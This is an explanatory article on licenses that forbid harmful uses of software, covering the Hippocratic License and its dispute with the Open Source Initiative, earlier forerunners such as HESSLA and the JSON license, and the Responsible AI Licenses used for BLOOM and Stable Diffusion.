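# Licenses that forbid harm: the Hippocratic License and Responsible AI Licenses

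## How a license can forbid a use, and why open source licenses do not

Some developers publish software or AI models under licenses that let anyone use, change and share the work but forbid harmful uses. The two best known are the Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which developers used to release the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A license is permission from a rights holder to copy, change or distribute a work on stated terms. A term that forbids certain uses is called a use restriction. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open source licenses, does not accept licenses with use restrictions, for reasons that go back to the 1990s.

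Ehmke's license is named after the Hippocratic Oath, a Greek text from between the fifth and third centuries BC in which a new physician swears by the healing gods to keep certain standards. The oath is traditionally credited to Hippocrates, though most modern scholars do not think he wrote it. The closest the oath comes to the phrase "first, do no harm" is a promise to "abstain from all intentional wrong-doing and harm".

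A medical oath binds the physician who swears it, whereas a software license restricts the people who download the software and leaves the programmer free to write anything. A programmer bound by a similar oath would refuse to write targeting software for missiles. But adding a use restriction to a general-purpose library is an attempt to stop other people from building it into targeting software, and for that the programmer needs some legal power over them. Copyright provides that power indirectly.

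### Conditions, covenants and copyleft

Copyright reserves a short list of acts to the author, mainly copying the work, making new works from it, distributing it and performing it in public. Anyone else needs permission for those acts. A public license gives everyone that permission in advance, with no signature required, usually in a text file alongside the code.

Spying on a neighbor is not one of the acts that copyright law reserves to the author, even if the spy uses the author's program. A license therefore has to forbid the spying through a condition or a covenant. A condition makes permission for a reserved act depend on not spying, so breaking it can be copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise not to spy, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

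Suppose Mira writes a mapping program and gives it away under a license that forbids tracking people without their consent. A detective agency copies the program onto forty office computers and uses it to follow its clients' spouses. If the ban is a condition, the agency had no permission to make those copies. Mira can sue for infringement and ask a court to order the agency to stop, and in the United States she may be able to claim damages without proving a loss. If the ban is a covenant, the copies are lawful, and Mira has to show that a contract existed and, usually, what the breach cost her, which may be nothing for a free program. Courts decide whether a term is a condition or a covenant largely from its wording. Either way, the spouses have no claim under the license unless its text gives them one.

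Mira's terms would do little if they bound only the first person to download the program. Copyleft, which comes from Richard Stallman's project to write a free operating system, GNU, is the model for terms that also bind later recipients. Stallman worried that a middleman could take free code, change it and sell the result as a proprietary product. Under copyleft, as the GNU Project explains it, anyone who redistributes the software, changed or not, must pass along the freedom to copy and change it. Licenses against harm apply this method to use restrictions through a pass-down clause, which requires anyone who redistributes the work or a version of it to impose the same restrictions.

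The borrowing from copyleft is inexact, because copyleft duties arise when somebody distributes a copy, while a use restriction is meant to reach people who only run the software. The GNU Lesser General Public License, a copyleft license reprinted in Debian's *COPYING* file for the circuit simulator ngspice, puts running a program outside its scope, so a person who only runs the software has nothing to comply with.

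### The rules against discrimination

The free software movement's definition rules out restrictions on use. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four essential freedoms, and the first, freedom 0, is "the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose".

The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's list of criteria for licenses, reaches the same result through two rules. Rule 5 in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) reads: "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Rule 6 bars a license from restricting "anyone from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", with business and genetic research as the examples. A license that excludes one police force fails rule 5, while one that forbids everyone to use the program for surveillance fails rule 6. Ehmke challenged these rules in 2019.

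The OSI says that rule 5 is meant to let the widest range of people contribute, and that the main aim of rule 6 is to prohibit "license traps" that keep open source software out of commercial use. Neither reason is aimed at bans on harmful uses such as torture, but the wording of the rules prohibits those bans too.

Bruce Perens, the programmer who drafted both rules, gave broader reasons for them in *The Open Source Definition* (1999). He wrote that software must be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organization, and that arguments like the one over abortion belong in Congress. He first wrote the rules in July 1997 as part of the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which sorted licenses into free and non-free for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers assemble entirely from free software. He later removed the references to Debian to make the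 Open Source Definition.

Perens's example of what the rules should prevent was a University of California, Berkeley license that barred the police of South Africa from using SPICE, a program for simulating electronic circuits. By the time he came across it, apartheid was over and the force had Black officers, but the ban remained. In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Perens adds that the police never had any use for a circuit simulator, so the ban had been symbolic from the start. It still led Debian to put SPICE in its non-free archive, and people who had built their own versions had to keep the restriction. Perens (2018), in *When Licenses Discriminate*, recalls that it was impossible at the time to get the university to change the license. He drew from the episode the principle of "Freedom for Everyone, not Freedom For People I Approve Of".

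Documents from the period support only part of this. Philippe Troin, a Debian volunteer, asked Berkeley for the SPICE terms in the summer of 1997. Troin's *Spice copyright* (1997) reproduces the general research license that Berkeley sent, which was revised in October 1994 and does not mention South Africa. It required users to obey US export rules and forbade them to charge for the university's code. A year later, Troin's *Re: spice3 license and richard stallman* (1998) described the obstacles as the ban on charging and a form that might need signing, and reported that Berkeley had ended up ignoring Troin's requests for clarification.

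A South African ban does appear in Berkeley's terms for a different product, the BSD operating system. The University of California's *Addendum Number One to Fourth Berkeley Software Distribution License* (1986) required foreign licensees to promise to keep the software from the military and police of South Africa and Namibia, and from "apartheid-enforcing entities" on a list in the US export regulations. The University of California (1992) was still using a version of the clause six years later. Older copies of SPICE may have carried a similar clause, or Perens may have confused two Berkeley licenses. The addendum also suggests that the ban owed at least as much to US export law as to the university's moral objections. The OSI's notes on rule 5 say that a license may remind people that export law exists but may not include the restrictions in its own terms.

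The lesson Perens took from SPICE, about who can undo a term, still holds. A legislature can repeal a sanction for everyone at once, but a restriction in a license stays until the rights holder lifts it, and the rights holder might not respond to requests. Berkeley moved SPICE to the permissive BSD license on July 17, 2007, almost ten years after Troin first wrote.

### Stallman's argument from accumulation

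Perens's story is about one ban that became outdated, but Richard Stallman's objection would apply even if every ban were new and sincere. His essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* begins with the variety of things people would like to forbid. The animal rights group PETA proposed a license against using software to cause pain to animals with a spine. Someone else might forbid stem cell experiments or drawings of Mohammad. Stallman considers all of these activities legitimate, but he expects some readers to disagree and says that their disagreement is his point.

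An operating system combines the work of many authors. If each may ban a use, one program will exclude meat processing, another only pork, and a third everything that is not kosher. The result, he writes, is a system "that you could not count on for any purpose". Before each task, users would have to check the licenses of the programs they chose and of the hundreds of components that those programs link with, invoke or communicate with.

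In a hypothetical system of 300 components, each with an independent 1 percent chance of carrying a ban that affects the task at hand, the chance that at least one ban applies is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The figure is this high mostly because the chances are assumed to be independent. If all 300 developers used the same list of forbidden uses, there would be one list to check, and the chance that it banned the task would still be 1 percent. The argument is therefore very strong against each developer writing a private ban, but much weaker against a standard text that everybody shares. Stallman's examples give little reason to expect that people with such different ethical views could agree on one.

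He predicts that most users would move to proprietary systems. That seems less certain to me, since proprietary licenses also contain use restrictions.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is less certain, since proprietary licenses contain use restrictions of their own."]

Perens's 2018 post describes one such case. Intel issued a security update for its processors under terms that forbade anyone to publish benchmark results, and changed the terms after he and others complained.

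Stallman also argues that developers should not have such power over what users do, however few bans there are. He asks the reader to imagine a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write. People will write terrible things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but he thinks the pen maker still should not control what they write. In his view, developers may properly decide which features to build. He also doubts that such terms would restrain a state, but his objection to the power would stand even if they did.

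### Two forerunners

Two licenses from 2002 tried to forbid certain uses. On November 25 of that year, Hacktivismo (2002), a group of hackers and human rights activists, announced the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement, or HESSLA. The group's founder, Oxblood Ruffin, called it the first link between technology transfer and the protection of human rights, though Berkeley's addendum of 1986 had already made one.

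The license forbids using the software to violate human rights, monitor individuals or censor published information. It bars any government with a policy or practice of violating human rights from using the software at all, and it forbids adding spyware to modified versions. Its drafters accepted that US copyright law gives an author no exclusive right over the use of a program, so they relied on control over copying and on contract. Nobody may pass a copy to a person who has not accepted the terms, and any use counts as acceptance. The terms are conditions, so permission ends if the licensee breaks any of them, but they are also promises that continue to bind a violator. A government that uses the software also waives sovereign immunity, the doctrine that protects states from suits they have not consented to, and end users may sue that government themselves.

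Hacktivismo was ready to answer the free software movement by arguing that the GNU General Public License (GPL), the main copyleft license, also makes permission conditional on complying with a political aim, since it forbids people to make proprietary versions. The methods are comparable, but the GPL does not restrict running a program.

The GNU Project's *The HESSLA's Problems* said that Hacktivismo's license, the HESSLA, would be the place to make an exception to free software principles if the project ever made one, but it rejected doing so. It argued that the GPL lets anyone find spyware in the source code and publish a clean version, and that an abusive government can use other software. People who shared Hacktivismo's goals but held to free software principles could not contribute to the code.

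HESSLA was never widely used. eWeek's *Hackers Fight Censorship, Human Rights Violations* noted at the launch that it did not yet cover Camera/Shy, the group's existing program for hiding messages in images. The license text, numbered 0.1, advised most other authors to use the GPL, or both licenses at once. Offering both weakens the use restrictions, because a user can avoid them by choosing the GPL. One later product, the xB Browser, used a license derived from HESSLA for a time.

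The other forerunner is *The JSON License* (2002), which Douglas Crockford, who popularized the data format JSON, used for his reference code. It adds one sentence to the short, permissive MIT License: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." This sentence comes under the words "subject to the following conditions", so on its face, anyone who uses the software for evil infringes its copyright.

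Crockford tells the story as a joke in a talk that the GitHub user Protonk transcribed. In late 2002 the president was pursuing "evildoers", and Crockford wanted to do his part. About once a year someone wrote to complain, sometimes because they could not tell whether others would consider their work evil. Lawyers at IBM also wrote every year. They were fairly sure that IBM would do no evil with JSLint, his tool for checking JavaScript code, but could not vouch for its customers. The attorney thanked Crockford when he gave permission to "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions, to use JSLint for evil".

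On this evidence, the clause stopped the people who read licenses carefully. Free software organizations also read it carefully. A Hacker News commenter quotes the Free Software Foundation as saying that the restriction may be unenforceable but "we cannot presume that", so the license is nonfree. The same commenter found that Crockford's JSON files on GitHub now carry a public domain notice that doesn't mention good or evil.

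## The Hippocratic License and the dispute with the Open Source Initiative

Unlike Crockford, Ehmke meant her license seriously. In September 2019 protesters were pressing technology companies to stop working for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), largely because of the government's policy of separating migrant families at the Mexican border. One was Chef, a Seattle firm whose software configures servers.

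After an activist drew attention to Chef's contract on Twitter, former employee Seth Vargo learned that immigration authorities were using code he had written. He deleted it from public repositories on September 19, according to GeekWire, and some customers' systems failed before Chef fixed the problem overnight. Ehmke recounts in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* (2020) that Chef claimed to own the code and republished it under its own name. Because the code was open source, anyone could republish it, whether or not they owned it.

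Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, first told employees that the company should not choose among government agencies. On September 23, Chef announced that it would not renew its contracts with ICE and US Customs and Border Protection. Vargo's deletion had lasted less than a day, but the publicity seems to have led to Chef's decision. Ehmke wanted to give developers in Vargo's position some legal control as well, and on September 22 she launched the Hippocratic License.

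### From one sentence to arbitration

The first version of the Hippocratic License was the MIT License with one added sentence, which Prakash quotes in *The Great Open Source Divide* (2019). The sentence forbade using the software for activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of "underprivileged individuals or groups". This included economic well-being as well as physical and mental well-being.

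Prakash complained that Ehmke's sentence protected only the underprivileged. Perens thought harm was too contested a concept for a license. The classical Hippocratic Oath forbids physicians to give an abortive remedy or a deadly drug, but Perens supports legal abortion and a dignified death for the hopelessly ill. He argued that Ehmke's sentence would rule out wars of liberation, such as the one his father fought against the Nazis in Europe, because the losers of a war become underprivileged. He said it would also rule out ordinary competition, because every successful free program takes business from some maker of proprietary software.

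By early October Ehmke had changed the sentence. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v1.1* protects all "other individuals or groups", but only against harm that violates the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *An Open Source License That Requires Users to Do No Harm* (Finley, 2019), Ehmke said that the declaration was 70 years old and had a well-established meaning. The change largely answers Perens's point about competition, because the declaration gives nobody a right to be free of competitors. It answers his point about war less fully, because the declaration contains a right to life but no test for when a war is just.

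Version 1.2 added a rule that a company using the software to provide an online service had to forbid its customers from using that service for harm. Without this rule, a contractor could have complied with the license while its client used the service to cause harm.

Version 2.0, the first that lawyers helped to draft, came out in February 2020. It replaced the single sentence with two tests. The first forbade any use that violated applicable laws protecting human, civil, labor, privacy, environmental or similar rights. If the laws of several jurisdictions applied, the most protective one governed. The second test referred to the principles in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in the UN Global Compact, a UN code for businesses. A developer who learned of an alleged violation of these principles could give the user 90 days to respond, and could then end the license, giving the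 user another 90 days to stop using the software.

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licenses, went through this version clause by clause in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*. The license only "advised" users to consult the UN documents, so Mitchell could not tell whether they were binding. If they were, the bigger problem was that the declaration consists of broad statements rather than rules of conduct. Article 16 gives "men and women of full age" the right to marry, and Mitchell asked whether a registry could use the software to turn away same-sex couples. Article 24 gives everyone the right to rest, leisure and paid holidays, and it is hard to see how a program's user would comply with that. Mitchell advised, "Don't incorporate your code of ethics by reference", meaning that the drafters should debate and write the rules themselves.

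An attorney who assessed the same version in Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use* was more worried about who would apply the principles. The developer could end the license based on any allegation, including their own, which made the developer "judge, jury, and executioner". The clause on laws also meant that small offenses could bring heavier penalties. If the Linux kernel carried the license, a company that inadvertently broke a labor law could lose the right to run its servers, when it would normally pay a modest fine.

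In March 2020, after working with a volunteer legal team, Ehmke released version 2.1, which dealt with both lawyers' procedural complaints. The new text makes the principles binding by stating that the user "shall use the Software in a manner consistent with" them. Disputes about the principles go to arbitration under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, a procedure for claims that a business has violated human rights. Normally one arbitrator decides, and all submissions, evidence and rulings are public unless both sides agree otherwise. If a user declines to take part, the license ends immediately.

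These terms cannot force anyone into a public hearing, but a company that has built a product on the software must replace the software to avoid one. The developer no longer decides alone, which answers the Sonar attorney's main objection. The arbitration clause does not cover a claim that the user broke a human rights law, rather than a principle, unless the parties dispute whether that law conflicts with the principles.

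Mitchell's objection to borrowing the declaration remained. In a message to the OSI's mailing list, *Ethical open source licensing* (2020), Ehmke defended the borrowing by arguing that the norms are widely agreed. She wrote that the license did not depend on anyone's personal beliefs, since representatives of all the world's nations had together set a minimum of freedoms for every human being. Florian Weimer (2020) agreed in reply that the rights themselves are fairly clear, but wrote that people dispute which organizations can violate them, whether a person can waive them, and how to weigh one right against another.

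An arbitrator would face those questions in a case like Chef's. Ehmke's example was Palantir, a data analysis company that supplied ICE. Van Lindberg (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, argued that the clause on laws would not stop Palantir. No court had found ICE's practices illegal, and even if one did, selling ICE a lawful product would usually remain legal. Lindberg's argument covered only that clause. The binding principles in version 2.1 could apply to Palantir, but only if an arbitrator held a supplier responsible for its customer's acts. Ehmke expected the license to deter Palantir before any dispute reached an arbitrator. She wrote that Palantir's lawyers would never approve such software because its discovery in a project for ICE would be a public relations disaster.

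### Version 3.0 and conduct outside the software

By 2021 Ehmke's movement had a nonprofit, the Organization for Ethical Source, which released version 3.0 of the license that October. Sameeul Haque, an attorney at its partner Corporate Accountability Lab, wrote the text with advice from other lawyers, human rights specialists and open source developers. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) comes close to following Mitchell's advice, because it states 14 core standards in its own words and cites the Universal Declaration and various treaties only as context.

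Twelve of the standards prohibit unlawful killing, holding people in slavery or forced labor, contributing to slavery or unlawful child labor, torture, discrimination, blocking access to the courts, arbitrary detention, invasion of privacy, arbitrary seizure of property, driving indigenous peoples off their land, interfering with workers' right to organize, and illegal environmental harm. The other two require equal pay for equal work and reasonable working hours with paid holidays.

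Of the two articles Mitchell uses as examples, the one on marriage has no counterpart in this text. However, the text bans discrimination based on sexual orientation and makes no exception for marriage law, so on its face a registry that turns away same-sex couples violates the ban. The text repeats the other article, on holidays, almost word for word and does not specify how many days or hours are enough.

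Versions 1 and 2 of the Hippocratic License restricted what people did with the software, while version 3.0 restricts what the licensee does anywhere in its business. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a library under version 3.0 to draw maps of its stores, and pays women less than men for stacking the same shelves. The license allows pay differences based on seniority, merit or output, but not on sex. If the chain doesn't correct the violation within 30 days of being notified, it loses all rights to the library, even though the library has nothing to do with pay. If a court finds that the chain violated the license's standards, it loses those rights immediately.

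The Hippocratic License makes its ethical standards conditions rather than covenants, so a licensee that violates them can lose its rights to the software. A licensee can also lose those rights because of its suppliers' conduct, and another clause is meant to let people harmed along the supply chain sue the licensee. Version 3.0 has no arbitration clause, and it doesn't specify who must notify the licensee of a violation or who judges whether the remedy is good enough.

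This breadth gives a developer leverage over an abusive company that uses the code for something harmless. It also makes the license much harder to accept. A lawyer reviewing version 2.1 had to ask what the company would do with one library, but version 3.0 requires the lawyer to look into payroll, working hours, union relations and suppliers, even if the library may save a programmer only a week's work.

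Developers can add any of 16 optional modules to the core, and most of these exclude users for what they are or whom they deal with:

- The military module excludes any entity that conducts military activities, along with its agents and representatives.
- The law enforcement module excludes anyone who sells goods or services to a law enforcement agency. That includes a caterer who delivers lunch to a police station, but on the wording a police department that has no contracts with other agencies can still use the software.
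- The mass surveillance module applies to government agencies and multinational corporations that take part in mass surveillance, so a surveillance company that operates in one country escapes it unless it acts for one of them.

Others exclude fossil fuel and mining companies, businesses that buy goods from China's Xinjiang region, and targets of the movement to boycott Israel. One requires companies with a board of directors to give low-paid workers 30 percent of the seats.

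The Organization for Ethical Source still defends the license by pointing to standards that the great majority of nations accept, from which it says it took principles that "can and should be applied to private actors". That defense fits most of the core, but not a boycott of Israel or seats for workers on boards, because governments disagree about both. The modules also weaken the best reply to Stallman's argument from accumulation, which is that all developers share a single list. A developer can switch each of the sixteen modules on or off, which makes 65,536 possible licenses. One module is a strict pass-down clause that requires any derivative work to carry exactly the same terms, so two projects that use it cannot combine their code if they differ in any other module.

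### The argument over the name "open source"

On September 23, 2019, the day after the launch, the OSI asked Ehmke on Twitter to change the license's introduction because readers might think that the license, and software under it, were open source. Ehmke thanked the OSI but said its rules were at fault: "That's not a license problem. That's an Open Source™ problem." The day before, she had written that the OSI and the Free Software Foundation were not the real arbiters of terms like "open source" and that "We are". Prakash asked whom she meant by "we", since many open source developers disagreed with her.

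Ehmke told Finley that the Open Source Definition was "horribly dated", and that she hoped developers would either press the OSI to change it or create another. She had not yet submitted the license to the OSI for review. In October 2019 she published an alternative, the Ethical Source Definition. By her summary, an ethical source project must benefit the commons, be developed in the open, enforce a code of conduct, put accessibility first and protect users' privacy. None of these criteria bans harmful uses, so the movement was broader than the license. A working group of more than a hundred lawyers, developers and activists formed in November. In January 2020 Ehmke launched Icebreaker, a website listing thousands of open source libraries that Palantir used.

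In March 2020 Ehmke changed her argument. She wrote on the OSI's mailing list that the license already satisfied the rules against discrimination, because it barred human rights violations and excluded no person, group or field of endeavor. The FAQ for version 2.1, in a copy at alchemi.dev, likewise argues that anyone may use the software in any field and that the restrictions on particular activities apply equally to everybody. It also says that the author believed the license met the Open Source Definition, and that a decision by the OSI was pending.

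The argument is strongest for an act like torture, which few people would call a field of endeavor. It is weaker when the forbidden act is somebody's line of work. Detaining migrants is a large part of what ICE does, and a ban on using software for unlawful detention was meant to affect ICE in particular. Two days after making the argument, Ehmke proposed revising the words "field of endeavor" to close what she called the loophole that "evil people deserve freedom, too", a change that would have been unnecessary if the license already met the rule. Lindberg replied that the US Bill of Rights protects people whose views others detest, and that principled people defend it for that reason. In the same discussion, Gil Yehuda (2020) considered ethical source a separate movement that was welcome to exist but lacked many of the OSI's fundamental values.

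Ehmke also tried to change the OSI from within. She and Tobie Langel, another leader of the working group, ran for its board that month. Her candidate statement opened with a line from the OSI's FAQ: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." She and Langel both lost. According to the OSI (2020), 15 candidates ran for two individual seats, and the winners received 224 and 198 votes. Ehmke came fifth with 82, and Langel received 36.

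Ehmke reported in a post for the Organization for Ethical Source (2020) that she and Langel had "collectively" won votes from 35 percent of the voting members. Their 118 votes were only 11 percent of the 1,061 cast for those seats, but both figures can be right if members could vote for several candidates. At most 118 people voted for either of them, so a share of 35 percent implies no more than about 337 voters, who would have chosen more than three candidates each on average. The OSI's results do not include the number of voters. Even if the 35 percent figure is right, members who voted for Ehmke or Langel did not necessarily want to rewrite the definition.

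After the election, Ehmke asked the new board for an official liaison with her movement, a working group to review the Open Source Definition, and a community manager to deal with the harassment she and others had faced during the campaign. The definition still contains its rules against discrimination, and the Organization for Ethical Source no longer claims to meet them. It acknowledges in its FAQ for version 3.0 that the license does not conform to them "by design". It would have been hard to claim otherwise, because version 3.0 has a module that excludes every entity with military activities. That is discrimination against a group on any reading, and Ehmke had denied that the license discriminated in this way.

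### Who uses the license

Few projects used the license when Finley wrote about it in October 2019, and Ehmke was not yet using it herself. An archived copy of the official list of adopters includes a claim of "hundreds of projects" and names 26, including a card game and a programming book. Two of the 26 have a very wide reach.

The first is vcr, which records a program's web requests so that Ruby programmers can replay them in tests. More than 15,000 other repositories depended on it when it adopted the license in early 2020. Its lead author, Kurtis Rainbolt-Greene, explained that until then anyone could use the work "for things that should be opposed on an ethical level". The Sonar attorney predicted that most users would never notice the change, that cautious companies would reject any license missing from their approved list, and that very few would read the text. The attorney had some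 sympathy for the license's goals but advised colleagues to stay on the last version of vcr under the MIT License.

Debian did the same. In March 2021, a volunteer noticed that the license violated Debian's guidelines and feared that the project would have to remove vcr and switch off the tests of packages that relied on it. Debian's *ruby-vcr* (2021) records that another volunteer went back to version 5.0.0 and found that all six dependent packages still passed their tests. People who dislike a new license can usually keep using the old version, because its original license still applies.

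The vcr project has continued, with a release in December 2025. RubyGems' *vcr 6.3.0* (2024) shows 153.5 million downloads, including versions from before the change, and lists both the Hippocratic License 2.1 and the MIT License. If users may choose either license, they can avoid the use restrictions by choosing MIT, as they could with HESSLA and the GPL. Users of Animate.css, a popular set of web animations, could also avoid the restrictions. Its maintainers put the code on GitHub under the Hippocratic License, but told a user there to "feel free" to take the release on the package registry npm, which was still under the MIT License.

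The other widely used project is react-leaflet, which puts interactive maps into web pages. Every release since version 3 is licensed only under the Hippocratic License 2.1. Snyk's *react-leaflet vulnerabilities* gives an average of 892,100 downloads a week. Many of these come from servers that fetch the package automatically each time they build a website, so the figure measures how widely the license is distributed, not how many people have knowingly agreed to it.

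Some companies do notice the license. In June 2024 a customer of the software company Optimizely asked it to add the license to its approved list, so that packages like react-leaflet would stop causing problems when developers deployed their sites. The Urban Intelligence Platform, a small mapping project, replaced react-leaflet in December 2025 so that all its web components would have MIT-compatible licenses. Both cases fit the attorney's prediction that companies would check licenses against a list. Neither the customer nor the mapping project is known to have planned any use that the license forbids.

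Version 3.0 has caught on much less than 2.1. SPDX, the standard catalog of license names that automated checkers rely on, lists 2.1 but not 3.0. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open source projects, counted 30 stars for version 3.0's GitHub repository in 2024, against more than 5,500 for react-leaflet. Most people who come across the Hippocratic License therefore get the version with public arbitration rather than 3.0, which sets terms for how they pay workers.

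The Organization for Ethical Source is still active, with Ehmke as executive director, but its main recent project is the Contributor Covenant rather than the Hippocratic License. Ehmke first wrote the covenant, a code of conduct for open source projects, in 2014, and the organization released version 3.0 in July 2025 (Organization for Ethical Source, 2025). Thousands of communities use it, including the one that develops Linux. Like the license, the covenant met with hostility at first, but it governs how contributors treat each other and does not change the software's license, so a project can adopt it and remain open source. Haque offers free legal advice to developers who want to use the Hippocratic License, although Corporate Accountability Lab does not take cases to court.

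## Responsible AI Licenses, from BLOOM and Stable Diffusion to today

Use restrictions have spread much further among AI models than among ordinary software. According to its list of adopters, hundreds of projects used the Hippocratic License. By January 2024, about 41,700 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, carried a Responsible AI License (RAIL).

The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, also started before Ehmke did. Some sources date its first licenses to 2018 and others to 2019, probably because the drafting took so long. According to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*, researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM talked with a patent lawyer, Christopher Hines, for most of a year before he finished two licenses, one for source code and one for end users. The RAIL Initiative puts their release in January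 2019, eight months before the Hippocratic License. The founders wanted, for example, to stop an insurer from using a fitness app to raise its customers' premiums.

### One model, many uses

A single AI model can serve very different purposes, unlike specialized software such as a circuit simulator. The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a tool that can both speed up cancer diagnosis and power a surveillance system. Developers who worried about this seemed to have a choice between releasing a model without restrictions and holding it back. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2, and offered the next one, GPT-3, only through its own servers.

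McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, interviewed four developers who had chosen a license with use restrictions. The developers said they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources to adapt a license. The interviews help explain the choice, but they cannot show how common the worry is because all four developers had already picked such a license.

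*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the fullest case for the approach. Companies had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce, and legislation was slow. Licenses were available immediately and could make guidelines legally binding. To show how, the paper rewrote principles from the Montreal Declaration, a statement on responsible AI, as license clauses. One forbids imitating a person's voice or appearance to damage their reputation.

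Other clauses are based on known weaknesses of particular models. IBM had documented a weather model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and forecast poorly elsewhere, so the sample clause forbids using it outside that region. Another clause forbids using a caption generator to describe scenes to blind people, because it makes mistakes in poor light. The Hippocratic License, which is directed at people who do wrong, has no such clauses. These clauses also restrain well-meaning people who would trust a model too much.

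Contractor and colleagues expected the restrictions to be largely "self-enforced", because corporate lawyers review licenses and want to avoid litigation. This is plausible for companies, as IBM's annual letters to Crockford about the ban on evil in his license suggest, but much less plausible for someone making fake pictures of an ex-partner at home.

### What "RAIL" and "Open" mean

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* requires a RAIL to contain use restrictions and a pass-down clause that carries them over to copies and new versions. Letters at the end of the license's name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. A RAIL-MS, for example, restricts both a model and its code.

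The "Open" in OpenRAIL means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it, or their own versions of it, on any terms that keep the use restrictions. A license that allows only research can therefore be a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL.

The letters are useful because one AI system can have several licenses. The code behind the language model BLOOM is under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open source license. The use restrictions cover only BLOOM's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

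### The licenses for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

BigScience, an open research collaboration, created BLOOM and dated the model's license May 19, 2022 (BigScience, 2022). The RAIL Initiative helped write the license. Three months later, the research group CompVis released the image generator Stable Diffusion under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a license adapted for models that turn descriptions into images. Most of its text matches the BLOOM license word for word.

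Both licenses begin generously. They give everyone a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the model, and commercial use is allowed. An attachment then lists the forbidden uses, 13 for BLOOM and 11 for Stable Diffusion. Both lists forbid using the model:

- in any way that violates an applicable law;
- to generate verifiably false information in order to harm others;
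- to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as a prediction that someone will commit a crime.

Stable Diffusion's license omits BLOOM's requirement that users disclose when a text is machine-generated, as well as its ban on impersonation. The second omission is surprising because Stable Diffusion can produce realistic pictures of real people. A fake photograph meant to harm its subject would still break the license's rules against false information and defamation, but a harmless fake would not.

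A list of this kind is easier to apply than an appeal to human rights. An arbitrator applying version 2.1 of the Hippocratic License would have had to decide whether Palantir was responsible for what ICE did with its products. A company that used BLOOM to generate information for deportation cases would breach the model's license whether or not the deportations violated anyone's rights.

The wording also bars a lawyer from using BLOOM to draft a refugee's asylum application, because that generates information for an asylum process. The ban on breaking any applicable law makes no exception for unjust laws, so a dissident who used the model to write an illegal pamphlet would violate the license. Version 2 of the Hippocratic License avoided that problem by referring only to laws that protect rights.

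The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licenses also permit any use they don't list. Neither mentions weapons or the military, so an army may use BLOOM if it avoids the listed uses. Both licenses restrict only how people use the model. The supermarket chain that pays women less than men would lose its rights under version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, but it could still make posters with Stable Diffusion.

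#### Versions, outputs and updates

The pass-down clause requires anyone who distributes the model, or a version of it, to include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in any agreement that governs that model or version. A company that adapts BLOOM into a customer service chatbot may charge for the chatbot and keep its version of the weights secret, whereas the GPL would require it to share the source code of any program it distributed that was based on GPL code. But the company's contracts with customers must contain BLOOM's 13 restrictions.

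Although the clause uses the word "distribute", it also applies to companies that let customers use the model over the internet without giving them a copy. It also covers a new model that someone trains on BLOOM's answers to make it perform like BLOOM, even if the new model contains none of the original weights.

The licensors claim no rights in what the models produce, so Stable Diffusion's developers do not own its users' pictures. But the licensors hold each user accountable for the output "and its subsequent uses". Taken literally, this wording makes a user who generates a picture accountable for what strangers later do with it.

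The most disputed term was clause 7. It lets the licensor restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise" and update the model electronically, and it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, BigScience had in mind a critical failure that made an old version dangerous. Users feared that they would have to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. The machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher proposed a version of the license without the duty to update, called OpenRAIL++-M. In practice, the licensor can do little to restrict the model remotely once somebody has the weights on their own computer, unless the surrounding software includes a way to do it.

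The two licenses are ambiguous about whether their use restrictions are conditions or covenants. They grant permission "subject to" their terms, which suggests conditions. But the attachment opens with "You agree not to use", which sounds like a promise, and neither license states that breaking a use restriction ends the user's rights. A later license from BigCode, a project that builds models for writing code, removed the doubt by making compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants".

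### How many models carry use restrictions

In a 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues measured the share of licensed Hugging Face repositories that used RAILs. It rose from 1 percent (209 repositories) in September 2022 to 10 percent by January 2023 and 24 percent (41,700 of 174,163) by January 2024. Only the Apache license was more common.

Much of that growth came from Stable Diffusion. Image generators were the most common type of model under such a license, and anyone who published a modified version of Stable Diffusion had to keep the restrictions. Many of the 41,700 repositories therefore probably have a RAIL because of the pass-down clause, whether or not their owners support use restrictions. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licenses by downloads, RAIL came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

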